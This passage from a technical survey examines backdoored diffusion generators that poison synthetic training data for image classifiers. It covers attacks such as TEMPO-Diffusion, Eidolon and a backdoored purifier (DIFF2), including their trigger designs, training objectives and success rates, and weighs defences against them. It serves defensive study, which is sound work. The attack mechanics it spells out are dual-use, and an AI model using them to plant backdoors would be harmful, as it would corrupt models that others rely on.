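TEMPO-Diffusion attacks a generator that takes a class label, not a text-to-image model. Aiken and colleagues trained this generator themselves. They produced the images for their classifiers by in-painting, where the user supplies a picture with a marked box and the generator fills the box with an object of the requested class. The attack is still relevant here because the user only has to request the right class, and because it is activated by something that every diffusion model uses.

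BadDiffusion requires the attacker to add a signal to the starting noise. Aiken and colleagues instead make the signal so small (4 by 4 positions in their main experiments) that ordinary noise sometimes resembles it.

An attacker can rely on chance to activate the backdoor, and a rough calculation shows why the signal's size affects how often this happens. If the signal is a fixed pattern over n positions, each with one random value, its correlation with a random patch is typically about 1 ÷ √n, which is 0.25 for a 4 by 4 signal and 0.125 for an 8 by 8 one. If the generator reacted whenever the correlation exceeded 0.25, about 16% of random patches would activate the smaller signal and about 2% the larger. Aiken and colleagues measured rates of about 15% and 1% on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. The real generator doesn't apply such a simple rule, and they found that larger signals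 worked better when limited to the early or middle denoising steps.

The attacker trains the denoiser on two kinds of example. Ordinary examples use the standard objective. In the others, the attacker adds

w(t) · R

to the noise, where R is the signal and w(t) is zero outside a chosen window of steps. If the requested class is the one under attack, the denoiser learns to produce a picture with a magenta square. If it is any other class, the denoiser learns to produce an ordinary picture despite the signal. This second case is what ties the backdoor to a single class.

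Aiken and colleagues tried windows covering the first half, the middle half and the last half of 1,000 denoising steps. The first two activated the backdoor, but the last largely failed to. By the last half, the generator has already determined what the picture shows, which agrees with the order of events Lu and colleagues describe.

With the middle window, ordinary noise activated the backdoor in 2.7% to 28.5% of images of the affected class, depending on the dataset and design. The rate for other classes was zero or nearly zero. Aiken and colleagues write that the attacker determines the rate, but such a wide range suggests that the attacker has only loose control over it.

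The activation rate also depends on the sampling method. DDPM sampling adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM, which is faster, uses only the starting noise. In one CIFAR-10 design, planting the signal in the starting noise raised the activation rate from 15.0% to 20.3% with DDPM and from 11.7% to 98.4% with DDIM. Fresh noise probably weakens the planted signal but also gives the signal more chances to appear by accident.

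### Which picture ends up under which label

Aiken and colleagues tested three designs. If the affected class is the 50 km/h sign, for example, the user requests images of that sign and labels the resulting images "50 km/h", whatever they show.

| Design | What an affected image shows | What the labels teach the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A stop sign with the square | A stop sign with the square is a 50 km/h sign |
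| All-to-one | Any other sign with the square | Any sign with the square is a 50 km/h sign |
| Same-class | A 50 km/h sign with the square | The square is evidence of a 50 km/h sign |

The first two designs are mislabelled poisoning and the third is clean-label poisoning.

The paper is confusing about the first. Aiken and colleagues call the requested class the "victim class" and the depicted class the "target class", so the stop sign is the target in this example. They say the classifier should mistake a 50 km/h sign with the square for a stop sign, but it would learn the reverse from the labels. Their pseudocode would suit the stated aim, because it pastes the square on a picture of the requested class and gives that picture the other class's label. Their measurements, however, fit the table above, because the team looked for the square in images generated on request for the affected class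 and found it there.

Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that, under the one-to-one design, the classifiers also misclassified pictures from unrelated classes that carried the square, and conclude that the design isn't yet suitable for attacks on a single source class. The classifiers had learned to react to the square regardless of which picture it was on. Eidolon's patch spread to unprepared classes in a similar way.

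The reported attack success rate (ASR) may also count images that truly belong to the attacker's target class. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on clean data had ASRs of 11.60% and 11.04%, close to the 10% that such images would make up in a balanced test set. If the ASR does count them, most of this baseline consists of correct answers, and a high ASR in the one-to-one design means that nearly all classes are affected.

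### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Aiken and colleagues generated 5,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 per class for each of the two traffic-sign datasets, then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on them. The numbers of affected images below are estimates calculated from the activation rates with ordinary noise.

| Dataset | Design | Affected images, slow sampling | ASR, slow sampling | Affected images, fast sampling | ASR, fast sampling |
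|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 1,425 | 90.56% | 900 | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 750 | 94.97% | 585 | 69.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 440 | 96.46% | 510 | 49.20% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 223 | 80.32% | 219 | 98.53% |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 62 | 98.50% | 78 | 79.03% |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 115 | 28.37% | 109 | 17.62% |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 27 | 100.00% | 39 | 53.79% |
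| CALISA | All-to-one | 184 | 86.90% | 148 | 96.50% |
| CALISA | Same-class | 117 | 64.36% | 133 | 28.56% |

On the traffic signs, classifiers trained on clean data had ASRs between 0.70% and 3.86%, so the generated images caused nearly all of the effect. In the most extreme case, about 27 images among 40,000 for CALISA were enough to give an ASR of 100%. This result calls for caution, because about 39 images gave an ASR of only 53.79% with fast sampling. The fast-sampling activation rates also look like fractions of 128 test images, so the 3.9% rate used to estimate those 39 images probably represents five test images.

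Fast sampling lowered every ASR on CIFAR-10 but raised two of the six on traffic signs, so users can't rely on the choice of sampling method for protection.

CALISA adds a test on images of 128 by 128 pixels, which the Eidolon experiments lack. If Aiken and colleagues kept the square at 8 by 8 pixels for CALISA, it covered only 0.4% of each image, compared with 6.25% on CIFAR-10. A small pattern can thus infect a classifier for larger images, at least when the pattern is bright magenta. Aiken and colleagues chose the colour so that a program could count the squares. They write that a real attacker could use a subtler pattern, but they did not test one.

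Clean accuracy fell modestly, by at most 4.74 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.21 on GTSRB and 0.91 on CALISA. The paper's text mentions a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, which doesn't match its table.

These experiments also allow an unusually direct comparison of correct and incorrect labels, because they all use the same kind of generator, pattern and classifier. The same-class design had the lowest ASR in five of the six combinations of dataset and sampling method. On GTSRB with slow sampling, about 62 mislabelled images gave an ASR of 98.50%, while about 115 correctly labelled images gave 28.37%.

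The exception is CIFAR-10 with slow sampling, where the clean-label design did best. Objects in CIFAR-10 are harder to recognise than traffic signs. Classifiers trained on clean data were right about 84% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 98% on both sets of signs. The square adds little when a classifier can already identify a sign from its shape, but it helps more when the object is a small, blurred bird. Pan and colleagues' poisoned generators may have produced such different results on ImageNette and Caltech15 for a similar reason.

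### Whether wrong labels give the attack away

Lu and colleagues object that wrong labels would be obvious, but they don't test this. Their own description of the attack allows for a generator designed to flip labels.

The objection holds when the attacker uses a plain pattern and the user runs a label check, as the BLIP results in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* confirm. It fails if the user doesn't check the labels, as the two mislabelled designs of TEMPO-Diffusion show, or if the attacker has optimised the patch to pass the check, as in Eidolon.

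Eidolon's result doesn't make the mismatch any less obvious to a person, however. Lu and colleagues are therefore right about someone who opens the folder and looks, while Al Nahian and colleagues are right about automated checks of the kind they tested. Many users will rely on automated checks, because a program can get through 10,000 images much faster than a person.

Wrong labels produce a strong backdoor from few images, but a careful person can spot the mislabelled pictures. With correct labels, the pattern itself is the only visible sign of the attack, but the attacker generally needs more poisoned images or gets a lower ASR. Correct labels also suit an attacker who can't predict what users will type, because the prompt only needs to contain the class name to activate the backdoor.

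A clean result from a label check therefore makes plain mislabelled poisoning unlikely, but it gives little evidence about whether a dataset contains an optimised patch and none about whether it contains a faint pattern on correctly labelled pictures. Replacing every label with an independent model's answer would have the same limits, since the model would probably label Eidolon's patched dogs as cats and would label the striped airplanes as airplanes.

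### Which attack came first

Both groups claim to be first. Lu and colleagues call theirs the first backdoor attack on data augmentation with diffusion models, and the first study of the generative pipeline as a channel for backdoors. Al Nahian and colleagues write in the abstract of *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* that Eidolon spreads a backdoor from one diffusion model to many classifiers "for the first time". The Data-Chain Backdoor appeared in December 2025. Eidolon appeared in June 2026, at a conference that takes submissions months in advance, so the two groups may well have worked independently.

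Earlier work contradicts both broad claims. In 2023, Pan and colleagues infected classifiers using images from poisoned generators that needed no trigger word, although they did not try to design an attack that would spread.

Researchers were also discussing the danger to synthetic data before either paper. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put a backdoor into a ControlNet, an add-on that lets the user guide a generator with an outline, a depth map or a pose. When the guiding image contains a particular visual signal, the generator produces content of the attacker's choice. They present this as a threat to synthetic data pipelines, although the attack requires a user to supply a guiding image that contains the signal.

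Narrower versions of both claims are more plausible. Lu and colleagues appear to be the first to design a generator specifically to infect classifiers through correctly labelled images. Al Nahian and colleagues appear to be the first to show that mislabelled images from a text-to-image model can pass an automated label check and still infect a wide range of classifiers.

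## Checking the generator, the prompts and the images before training

### Comparing the download with the original

Before generating any images, a user can use a checksum to check that their copy of Stable Diffusion is unaltered. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. If the publisher posts a checksum beside each model file, the user can compute the checksum of the downloaded file and see whether it matches.

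This check would expose Eidolon if the attacker passed the tampered generator off as the original. The user has to check every part, because Eidolon alters the text encoder and the denoiser but not the VAE. Add-ons need checking too, since a ControlNet can carry a backdoor even when the generator is intact.

A checksum doesn't help with a generator that someone has openly adapted to a particular field, because its files should differ from the original's. Such a model may also have passed through several people, each of whom fine-tuned it and uploaded it again. Fine-tuning changes many weights even when nobody has added a backdoor, so a list of differences proves little unless it contradicts the publisher's description. If the publisher claims to have trained only the denoiser but the text encoder has also changed, the user has good reason to choose another generator.

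A matching checksum also doesn't show how the original was made. If someone had poisoned the training data, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, an honest publisher could release the resulting generator with a correct checksum. In TEMPO-Diffusion, the attacker is the original publisher.

Tampering with a generator can take less than a minute. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports times for several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. EvilEdit, which rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers, took 17 seconds and needed no training data. Rickrolling took just under five minutes, and BadT2I's pixel version took about seven hours. None of these attacks was designed to infect classifiers, but the results suggest that the time required would not deter many attackers.

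Researchers built the generators for the Eidolon, Data-Chain Backdoor, TEMPO-Diffusion and poisoned-caption experiments themselves. The results show what a tampered generator can do, but they can't be used to estimate how many are on hosting sites or how often users encounter them.

Replacing only the text encoder with a trusted copy should disable Eidolon and any other backdoor that relies on an altered encoder. It wouldn't stop the Data-Chain Backdoor, whose denoiser draws the pattern in response to the ordinary class name. The replacement may also make the pictures worse if the publisher retrained the encoder for a legitimate reason. These predictions are based on how the attacks work, and I would treat them as untested.

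### Signs of a tampered text encoder

A tampered encoder may also be detectable on ordinary prompts. Chen describes a localised semantic drift that spreads from the attack's target to related concepts and is especially strong among prompts about style. Chen's diagnostic framework, SEMAD, measures how far the encoder's vectors have moved and checks whether the outputs still match their prompts.

This seems to conflict with Eidolon's average encoder similarity of 0.97, but an average can hide a local change. Stable Diffusion's encoder has room for 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a vector for each position. If the 0.97 is an average over all 77, two vectors could have lost all resemblance to the originals while the other 75 stayed the same, and the average would still be 0.974. The lowest similarity at any position would be more informative:

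min over i of cos(T(w)ᵢ, T′(w)ᵢ)

Here T is the original encoder, T′ is the downloaded one and i is the position in the prompt w.

Comparing the finished pictures may reveal even less. Al Nahian and colleagues used CLIP to measure how alike their dog pictures were. The average similarity was 0.6904 among pictures from the original generator, 0.6927 among those from the tampered one, and 0.6889 between the two sets. A user who compared ordinary dog pictures this way would have found nothing suspicious.

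Eidolon's distortion could be greatest near "cat", but also near "dog", which the encoder substitutes, so a user should test every class name they plan to use. Anyone who has the original encoder can use it instead, so the comparison mainly helps them decide whether to trust the rest of the download.

Chen studied only backdoors that attackers had trained into text encoders, so a clean result would say little about the denoiser.

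### Searching the denoiser for a hidden signal

Elijah is a method for finding and removing backdoors that respond to a signal in the starting noise. It searches for a signal that consistently shifts the model's output as the picture forms. If it finds one, it checks whether the model is compromised, then retrains the model until the signal no longer causes the shift.

Lin and colleagues tested Elijah on four such attacks. They measured the mean squared error between the pixels of the output and those of the attacker's chosen picture, so a larger error after the defence is better. The error rose from 0.02 to 0.36 for BadDiffusion and from 0.03 to 0.16 for a related attack, VillanDiffusion. It rose only from 0.07 to 0.11 for TrojDiff and stayed at 0.095 for InviBackdoor, whose signal is nearly invisible. Lin and colleagues call the performance of current defences limited.

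TERD reconstructs the signal and then looks for it in the noise that the model receives. In tests, it classified all the clean and poisoned noise correctly for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

Neither method should help against Eidolon or the Data-Chain Backdoor, because neither attack uses a signal in the noise. TEMPO-Diffusion does use a signal, but it is small, affects a single class, and works only during part of the denoising process. Elijah might find it if the user repeated the search for every class, though Elijah assumes a lasting shift, which fits this attack poorly. With fast DDIM sampling, the user could apply a filter like TERD to discard starting noise that resembled the signal, but with DDPM the signal can appear in the fresh noise of a later step, after the filter has finished. *BackdoorDM* predates TEMPO-Diffusion and has no results for it.

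### Retraining the generator on clean photographs

The user could also continue training the generator on trusted photographs with correct captions, a method called clean fine-tuning. It is a proposed remedy for backdoored ControlNets, but these are add-ons to the generator, and success on them wouldn't show that the method works on a text encoder or a denoiser.

For the attacks on classifiers, whether further training on clean images removes the backdoor from the generator depends on what activates it. If a generator draws stripes on every airplane, clean photographs of airplanes would train it directly against doing so. Lu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion has difficulty learning their faint patterns under the usual training objective, so ordinary training might well remove them. TEMPO-Diffusion's backdoor may be vulnerable too, since some of the random noise used in clean training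 would resemble its signal, and the denoiser would learn to respond to that signal normally.

Eidolon's backdoor would probably be harder to remove by fine-tuning. Clean captions don't contain the misspelled trigger word or the made-up phrase for the patch, so training on them would never activate the hidden behaviour. Many fine-tuning programs also leave the text encoder unchanged. These are predictions. A user with only a few photographs per class might also damage the generator before removing the backdoor.

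### Keeping trigger words out of the prompts

A user can avoid accidental misspellings by writing one template, such as "a photo of a", and having a script add class names from a checked list. This also keeps out the typical words that Eidolon can use as triggers, unless the template or list contains one. The script should accept only ordinary letters, because some versions of Rickrolling and BadT2I respond to unusual or invisible characters, which a user could pick up by copying a prompt from a website.

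Using a single template sentence gives less variety in backgrounds and poses, which is why users have language models write many different prompts. A compromise is to keep the varied prompts but list every distinct word in them before generating images, and look closely at words that occur almost entirely with one class. Al Nahian and colleagues chose their typical words in much the same way.

None of this helps when the class name itself activates the backdoor. The Data-Chain Backdoor can use the class name as its trigger because its images still show the right object. Eidolon couldn't easily do the same, since every image requested with the word "cat" would then show something else, and the user would probably notice.

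Another defence, textual perturbation, changes each prompt slightly in the hope of breaking a trigger. It can replace words with synonyms, translate the prompt into Spanish, swap look-alike characters, or delete and rearrange letters. Lin and colleagues tested the synonym version on attacks that make the generator draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog:

| Attack | Attacker's success before | Attacker's success after |
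|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I, object version | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |

The defence made two of the four attacks more successful. The figures after the defence are suspiciously round, as are several other scores from the same test, so the test may have used few images.

For someone making training images, this defence could be worse than doing nothing. Deleting a letter can turn "cat" into the kind of misspelling that Eidolon uses, and replacing a word with a synonym can introduce a typical word. I know of no test of either effect, but a user worried about trigger words would have little reason to add random ones.

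### Testing each prompt for a trigger

Three other methods try to detect whether a prompt contains a trigger. They all need access to the generator, but the user doesn't have to know what the trigger is.

*T2IShield* (2024) examines the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In an ordinary prompt about a dog on a sofa, "dog" and "sofa" have different maps. A trigger can make the maps for all the words look alike, which the paper calls the assimilation phenomenon. One of its two tests uses the Frobenius norm, a measure of the overall size of a grid of numbers. If M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for word i, averaged over the denoising steps, and M̄ is the average map for the whole prompt, the idea is roughly to compute

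average over i of ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

and flag the prompt if the result is too small. The other test, covariance discriminant analysis, looks at how the maps vary together. Once a prompt has been flagged, T2IShield narrows down the trigger by binary search and edits the model so that the trigger acts like an empty string.

UFID changes the prompt at random, generates four pictures and measures how similar they are. If the pictures hardly change when the prompt does, part of the prompt is probably overriding the rest.

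Both methods work best when the trigger controls the whole picture. Lin and colleagues saw the assimilation phenomenon clearly in an attack that produces one fixed image, but not in EvilEdit, which replaces a single object. They suggest looking for mismatches instead, such as a map for "dog" that covers a cat.

Zhai, Li and colleagues introduced NaviT2I in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025. They found that removing a trigger from a prompt changes the denoiser's internal activity more than removing an ordinary word does, and that the difference is largest in the early steps. In one demonstration, they changed the prompt partway through generation, and the final picture followed the earlier prompt even when it had been used for fewer steps. NaviT2I therefore runs only the first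 denoising step, which avoids most of the computation needed to make a picture.

The method blanks out the words one at a time, ignoring common ones such as "the". Let c be the full prompt and cₖ the prompt without word k. The score for that word is

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) ÷ D(c, cₖ)

where δ is the average change in the denoiser's activity, summed over its layers, and D is the distance between the text encoder's outputs for the two prompts. Dividing by D allows for the fact that some words matter more to the meaning than others. NaviT2I then divides the highest score in the prompt by the average of the lower ones and flags the prompt if the ratio is unusually large compared with clean prompts.

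Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts based on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a prompt with a trigger scores as more suspicious than one without. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | T2IShield, covariance test | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
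| Rickrolling, style | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I patch, one-token trigger | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalisation | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

The attacks most like Eidolon are the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, which retrains the text encoder in a similar way, and BadT2I's patches. NaviT2I did well on both, while the other two methods were close to chance on the patch with a one-token trigger. At the threshold Zhai and colleagues used, NaviT2I classified about 91% of prompts correctly for each of Rickrolling and that patch. If scores for clean prompts are normally distributed, as the method assumes, that threshold rejects about 11.5% of clean prompts and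 catches about 94% of prompts with a trigger. About 30 of a user's 500 trigger prompts would then get through, fewer than the smallest number Al Nahian and colleagues seem to have tested.

This estimate assumes that NaviT2I works as well on prompts for training images as on MS-COCO captions, which contain about six words that it can test. "A photo of a cat" contains only two, so the score just compares "photo" with "cat", and the class name may look suspicious because the picture depends on it. Longer, varied prompts should suit the method better, and they are also the most likely to contain Eidolon's typical words.

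NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt, compared with about 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. Testing 10,000 different prompts would take about three and a half hours with NaviT2I, 21 hours with T2IShield and 92 hours with UFID. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% for the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling and 82.8% for the style version. UFID's AUROC was close to chance, and T2IShield couldn't run because it needs a UNet's attention maps.

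The results for T2IShield in *BackdoorDM* are harder to interpret. T2IShield cut the success rate of all five object-replacement attacks to zero, but it also cut accuracy on clean prompts to zero (from 83.41% for Rickrolling). Taken literally, this means the generator could no longer draw what users asked for. Lin and colleagues don't explain this, and it may be due to how the benchmark counted the results. They also give no defence results for attacks that add a patch, which would have been the most relevant here.

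Zhai and colleagues tested whether the methods flagged the right prompts, but didn't train classifiers on the remaining images. Their work also came out before Eidolon. I expect all three methods to fail against the Data-Chain Backdoor, because its trigger is the class name and the user can't throw away every prompt that contains it. TEMPO-Diffusion's prompts contain no trigger for the methods to find.

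### Checking labels with more than one model

After generating the images, a user can check their labels, but one model isn't enough, because 97.22% of Eidolon's patched images passed BLIP. The user could add models with different designs and training data and keep only the images on which they all agree. Multiplying the models' separate pass rates would probably underestimate how many patched images get through, because a patch that fools two models may well fool a third for the same reason.

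The extra checks would need to be quite strict. About 50 patched images among 10,000 gave an attack success rate of 50.26%, so if the set starts with 500 patched images, the models together have to remove more than 90% of them just to leave fewer than 50.

For a more independent check, the user can train a small classifier on only their own photographs and compare how often its predictions differ from the generated images' labels in each class. Individual predictions may be wrong, but a much higher rate of disagreement in one class would be a warning. In the CIFAR-10 job, the classifier would be right about 80% of the time. If half of the images labelled "cat" were patched pictures of other things and the patch didn't fool the classifier, its predictions would differ from nearly 60% of the "cat" labels but only about 20% of the others.

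The user can also hide one small region of the image at a time and rerun the label check. If the label changes from "cat" to "dog" when one corner is hidden, it probably depended on something in that corner. This method suits Eidolon's small patch, but it multiplies the number of checks and would not detect stripes across a correctly labelled airplane. Al Nahian and colleagues tested only the single check with BLIP, so the value of these additions is uncertain.

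### Looking at a sample

A person can often see what the checking model gets wrong. The main question is how many pictures to look at. If a share q of the pictures in a class are bad, the chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad picture, the user needs to look at 59 pictures if 5% are bad and 299 if 1% are. Looking at 59 from each of ten classes would take about half an hour at three seconds per picture. It's important to sample each class separately because, if the bad pictures all have the same label, they would be ten times rarer in the whole set than in that class.

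In the most extreme result from Aiken and colleagues, about 27 images out of 1,000 for the affected class were enough for an attack success rate of 100%. A sample of 59 images from that class would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them, and a bright magenta square on the wrong traffic sign is hard to miss.

Reviewers should look for details that repeat across images as well as for wrong objects. A reviewer who checks only whether each image shows, say, an airplane will approve every image from the Data-Chain Backdoor. Even a careful reviewer may miss a faint pattern, since each image looks plausible by itself.

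### Searching one class for a repeated pattern

A computer can look for patterns that are too faint for a person to see in a single picture. The simplest method is to average all the pictures in a class. The airplanes blur together, but stripes in the same position remain. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of σ across N pictures, the random variation in the average shrinks to

σ ÷ √N

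If the pixel values have a σ of 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, averaging 1,000 pictures reduces the noise to σ/√1,000, or about 2. Stripes with a strength of 10 should be easy to see in the average, even if they are hard to see in any one picture.

If the generator shifts the stripes from picture to picture, they will cancel out when the user averages the pictures. The user can instead measure how strongly each stripe spacing and direction appears in each picture, regardless of position, and average those measurements. Finding a small patch that moves around requires another method, such as cutting the pictures into squares and looking for near-identical ones. I expect all of these methods to work poorly on COMBAT, whose pattern changes with each picture.

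Real classes have repeated features too, such as the sky that tends to surround airplanes, and generated pictures may share a style that photographs lack. A reasonable approach is to subtract the average photograph of each class from the average generated picture, then look for a class where the difference is unlike the others. Trigger amplification may help, because a poisoned generator can produce the trigger for a given caption more often than the trigger appeared with that caption in the training data.

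In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the pattern appeared early in denoising, which suggests a test that needs less compute. A user could generate a few pictures of each class in only three or five denoising steps and look for one class with stripes or a texture that the others lack. Lu and colleagues knew that their generators were poisoned, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know what to look for would spot the pattern.

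### Which check could stop which attack

In the table, "tested" means someone tried the check on that attack. "Plausible" and "ineffective" are judgements based on how the attack works. "Poisoned captions" refers to the generators that Pan and colleagues trained on photographs with false captions.

| Check | Eidolon | Data-Chain Backdoor | TEMPO-Diffusion | Poisoned captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
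| Checksum from the original publisher | Plausible, if the model claims to be an unchanged copy | Plausible, if the model claims to be an unchanged copy | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Trusted copy of the text encoder | Plausible | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Elijah | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible, but a poor fit | Ineffective |
| Clean fine-tuning | Ineffective | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
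| Fixed, spell-checked template | Plausible | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| NaviT2I | Plausible | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Label check with one model | Tested with BLIP: 97.22% of patched images passed | Ineffective | Plausible for wrong labels | Plausible for wrong labels |
| Label checks with several unrelated models | Plausible | Ineffective | Plausible for wrong labels | Plausible for wrong labels |
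| Human review of each class | Plausible | Ineffective if the pattern is faint | Plausible | Plausible |
| Search for a repeated pattern | Plausible | Plausible for fixed patterns | Plausible | Plausible |

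## Testing and repairing the trained classifier

Users normally test a trained classifier on photographs held back from training. Those photographs don't contain the trigger pattern, so the backdoor stays inactive. Users may even choose the infected classifier because of its accuracy on this test.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-10, a classifier trained on photographs alone had a clean accuracy of 82.4%. When they poisoned the photographs directly with U-COMBAT, accuracy fell to 80.6%, which might have made a user suspicious. When the same pattern came through a generator they had trained from scratch, accuracy rose to 85.6%. An untampered generator would have done slightly better, but the user has none to compare with and sees only a gain of about three points.

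Testing on held-back generated images would be worse. If 1,000 of them include 50 patched dogs labelled "cat", an infected classifier gains accuracy by calling those dogs cats, while a clean classifier loses up to five percentage points by recognising them as dogs.

### Looking for an unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger pattern from the classifier. It assumes that getting a classifier to label a picture of a truck as a cat should normally require changing much of the picture, but that changing a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

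For each class k, the user searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly p replaces each pixel. The search minimises the average, over trusted photographs x, of

−log C(k | (1 − m)·x + m·p) + λ·|m|

where C is the classifier's probability for class k, |m| is the total size of the mask and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The user then compares the mask sizes s₁, s₂ and so on across the classes. The anomaly index for class k is

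|sₖ − median(s)| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. An index above 2 for an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor.

The result depends on how much the mask sizes of the other classes vary. Suppose the mask for "cat" covers 64 pixels, the size of Eidolon's smaller patch on a CIFAR-10 image. If the other nine mask sizes are evenly spaced from 110 to 150 pixels, the index for "cat" is about 3.4. If they are evenly spaced from 100 to 180, the index is about 1.9 and the test misses the patch.

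Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers infected through their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, but it detected neither SIG nor U-COMBAT. This is probably because both patterns cover the whole picture, while Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that a small mask can reproduce. The anomaly index was even lower for U-COMBAT than for the original COMBAT attack, but the two patterns differ, so passing the trigger through the generator may not be the cause.

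Neural Cleanse is better suited to Eidolon, because Eidolon's patch is small and works on nearly every picture. Even so, a classifier trained on few photographs may have weak spots in several classes, which would make the mask sizes vary more. The supplement to *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* reports no test with Neural Cleanse.

### Removing neurons that clean images don't use

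Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, builds on the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons become active only when the trigger pattern is present. The user runs clean photographs through the classifier, ranks its neurons by how active they are, and removes the least active ones step by step. If the backdoor uses separate neurons, they should be removed before the ones that recognise ordinary objects such as cats and trucks.

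Lu and colleagues measured clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) as they removed more neurons. They never found high accuracy together with a low ASR. When the poisoned images are correctly labelled, the classifier may detect the pattern using neurons that also respond to ordinary textures. If so, removing those neurons would lower both accuracy and the ASR. The classifier might detect Eidolon's bold patch with more specialised neurons, but that needs testing.

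Lu and colleagues had the trigger pattern, so they could check whether removing neurons lowered the ASR. A user without the trigger can only measure clean accuracy, so they won't know whether they have removed too few neurons or the wrong ones.

### Cleaning each image before classification

ZIP changes the classifier's input images, not the classifier itself. It first degrades each image, for example by blurring it, to break up any trigger pattern. A pretrained diffusion model restores the missing detail in the image, which then goes to the classifier. ZIP is a black-box defence because it needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas white-box defences such as Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning need access to its weights.

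Al Nahian and colleagues tried ZIP with its default settings on a WideResNet-28-2 infected by Eidolon:

| WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and generated images, no defence | 85.56% | 99.80% |
| The same classifier with ZIP | 52.62% | 18.68% |
| Photographs alone, no defence | 82.87% | Not reported |

ZIP removed most of the attack's effect, but the classifier then got nearly half of the clean images wrong. The user would do much better to throw away the generated images and train on the 4,000 photographs, which would lower accuracy by less than three points.

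Part of the remaining ASR may also be ordinary misclassification. If the 47.38% of wrong answers were spread evenly over nine classes, about 5% of images would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor.

Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on few real images are especially sensitive to the distortions purification introduces. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't compare them with a classifier trained on many real images. Alternatively, the default settings may have been too harsh for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Purification doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a different purification method on CIFAR-10 and measured clean accuracies between 89.2% and 93.0% with untampered diffusion models.

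ZIP also has to run every image through the diffusion model for as long as the classifier is in use. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that a white-box defence applied once, after training, would be more practical, but their supplement reports no results for one. The nearest evidence is that Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning failed against the Data-Chain Backdoor, a different attack, so white-box repair of Eidolon remains a reasonable idea without much support.

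### When the purifier is backdoored

A purifier is another downloaded diffusion model, and an attacker can tamper with it too. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called DIFF2. The attacker first computes a faint overlay r that makes a stand-in classifier give the wrong answer. Adding it to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·r

where α sets the strength of the overlay. An untampered purifier adds some noise to x′ and then removes it, which washes out most of the overlay. The attacker therefore trains the purifier to preserve it, by minimising

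L(x) + λ·L(x′)

where L is the usual noise-estimation error. The first term keeps the purifier working on ordinary pictures. The second teaches it to restore pictures with the overlay still in place.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified 11.6% of the pictures with the overlay after an untampered purifier had processed them, and 81.7% after a backdoored one had. When the attacker wanted one particular answer, the rates were 10.4% and 78.4%. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, at 89.2% with the untampered purifier and 89.0% with the backdoored one. The backdoored purifier also still worked against a standard adversarial attack, with an accuracy of 84.5% compared with 86.3% for the untampered one. A user who tested it on clean pictures or against that attack would have had little reason to reject it.

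The classifiers in these experiments had no backdoor of their own. A user who adds a purifier to suppress Eidolon could therefore introduce a second vulnerability. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise warns that a backdoored purifier can compromise a whole system.

DIFF2 worked much less well on a vision transformer, where the targeted ASR was 10.4%, and its overlay had to cover most of the picture. Li and colleagues designed it for a faint overlay, so their results don't show whether a purifier could be trained to preserve Eidolon's bolder patch.

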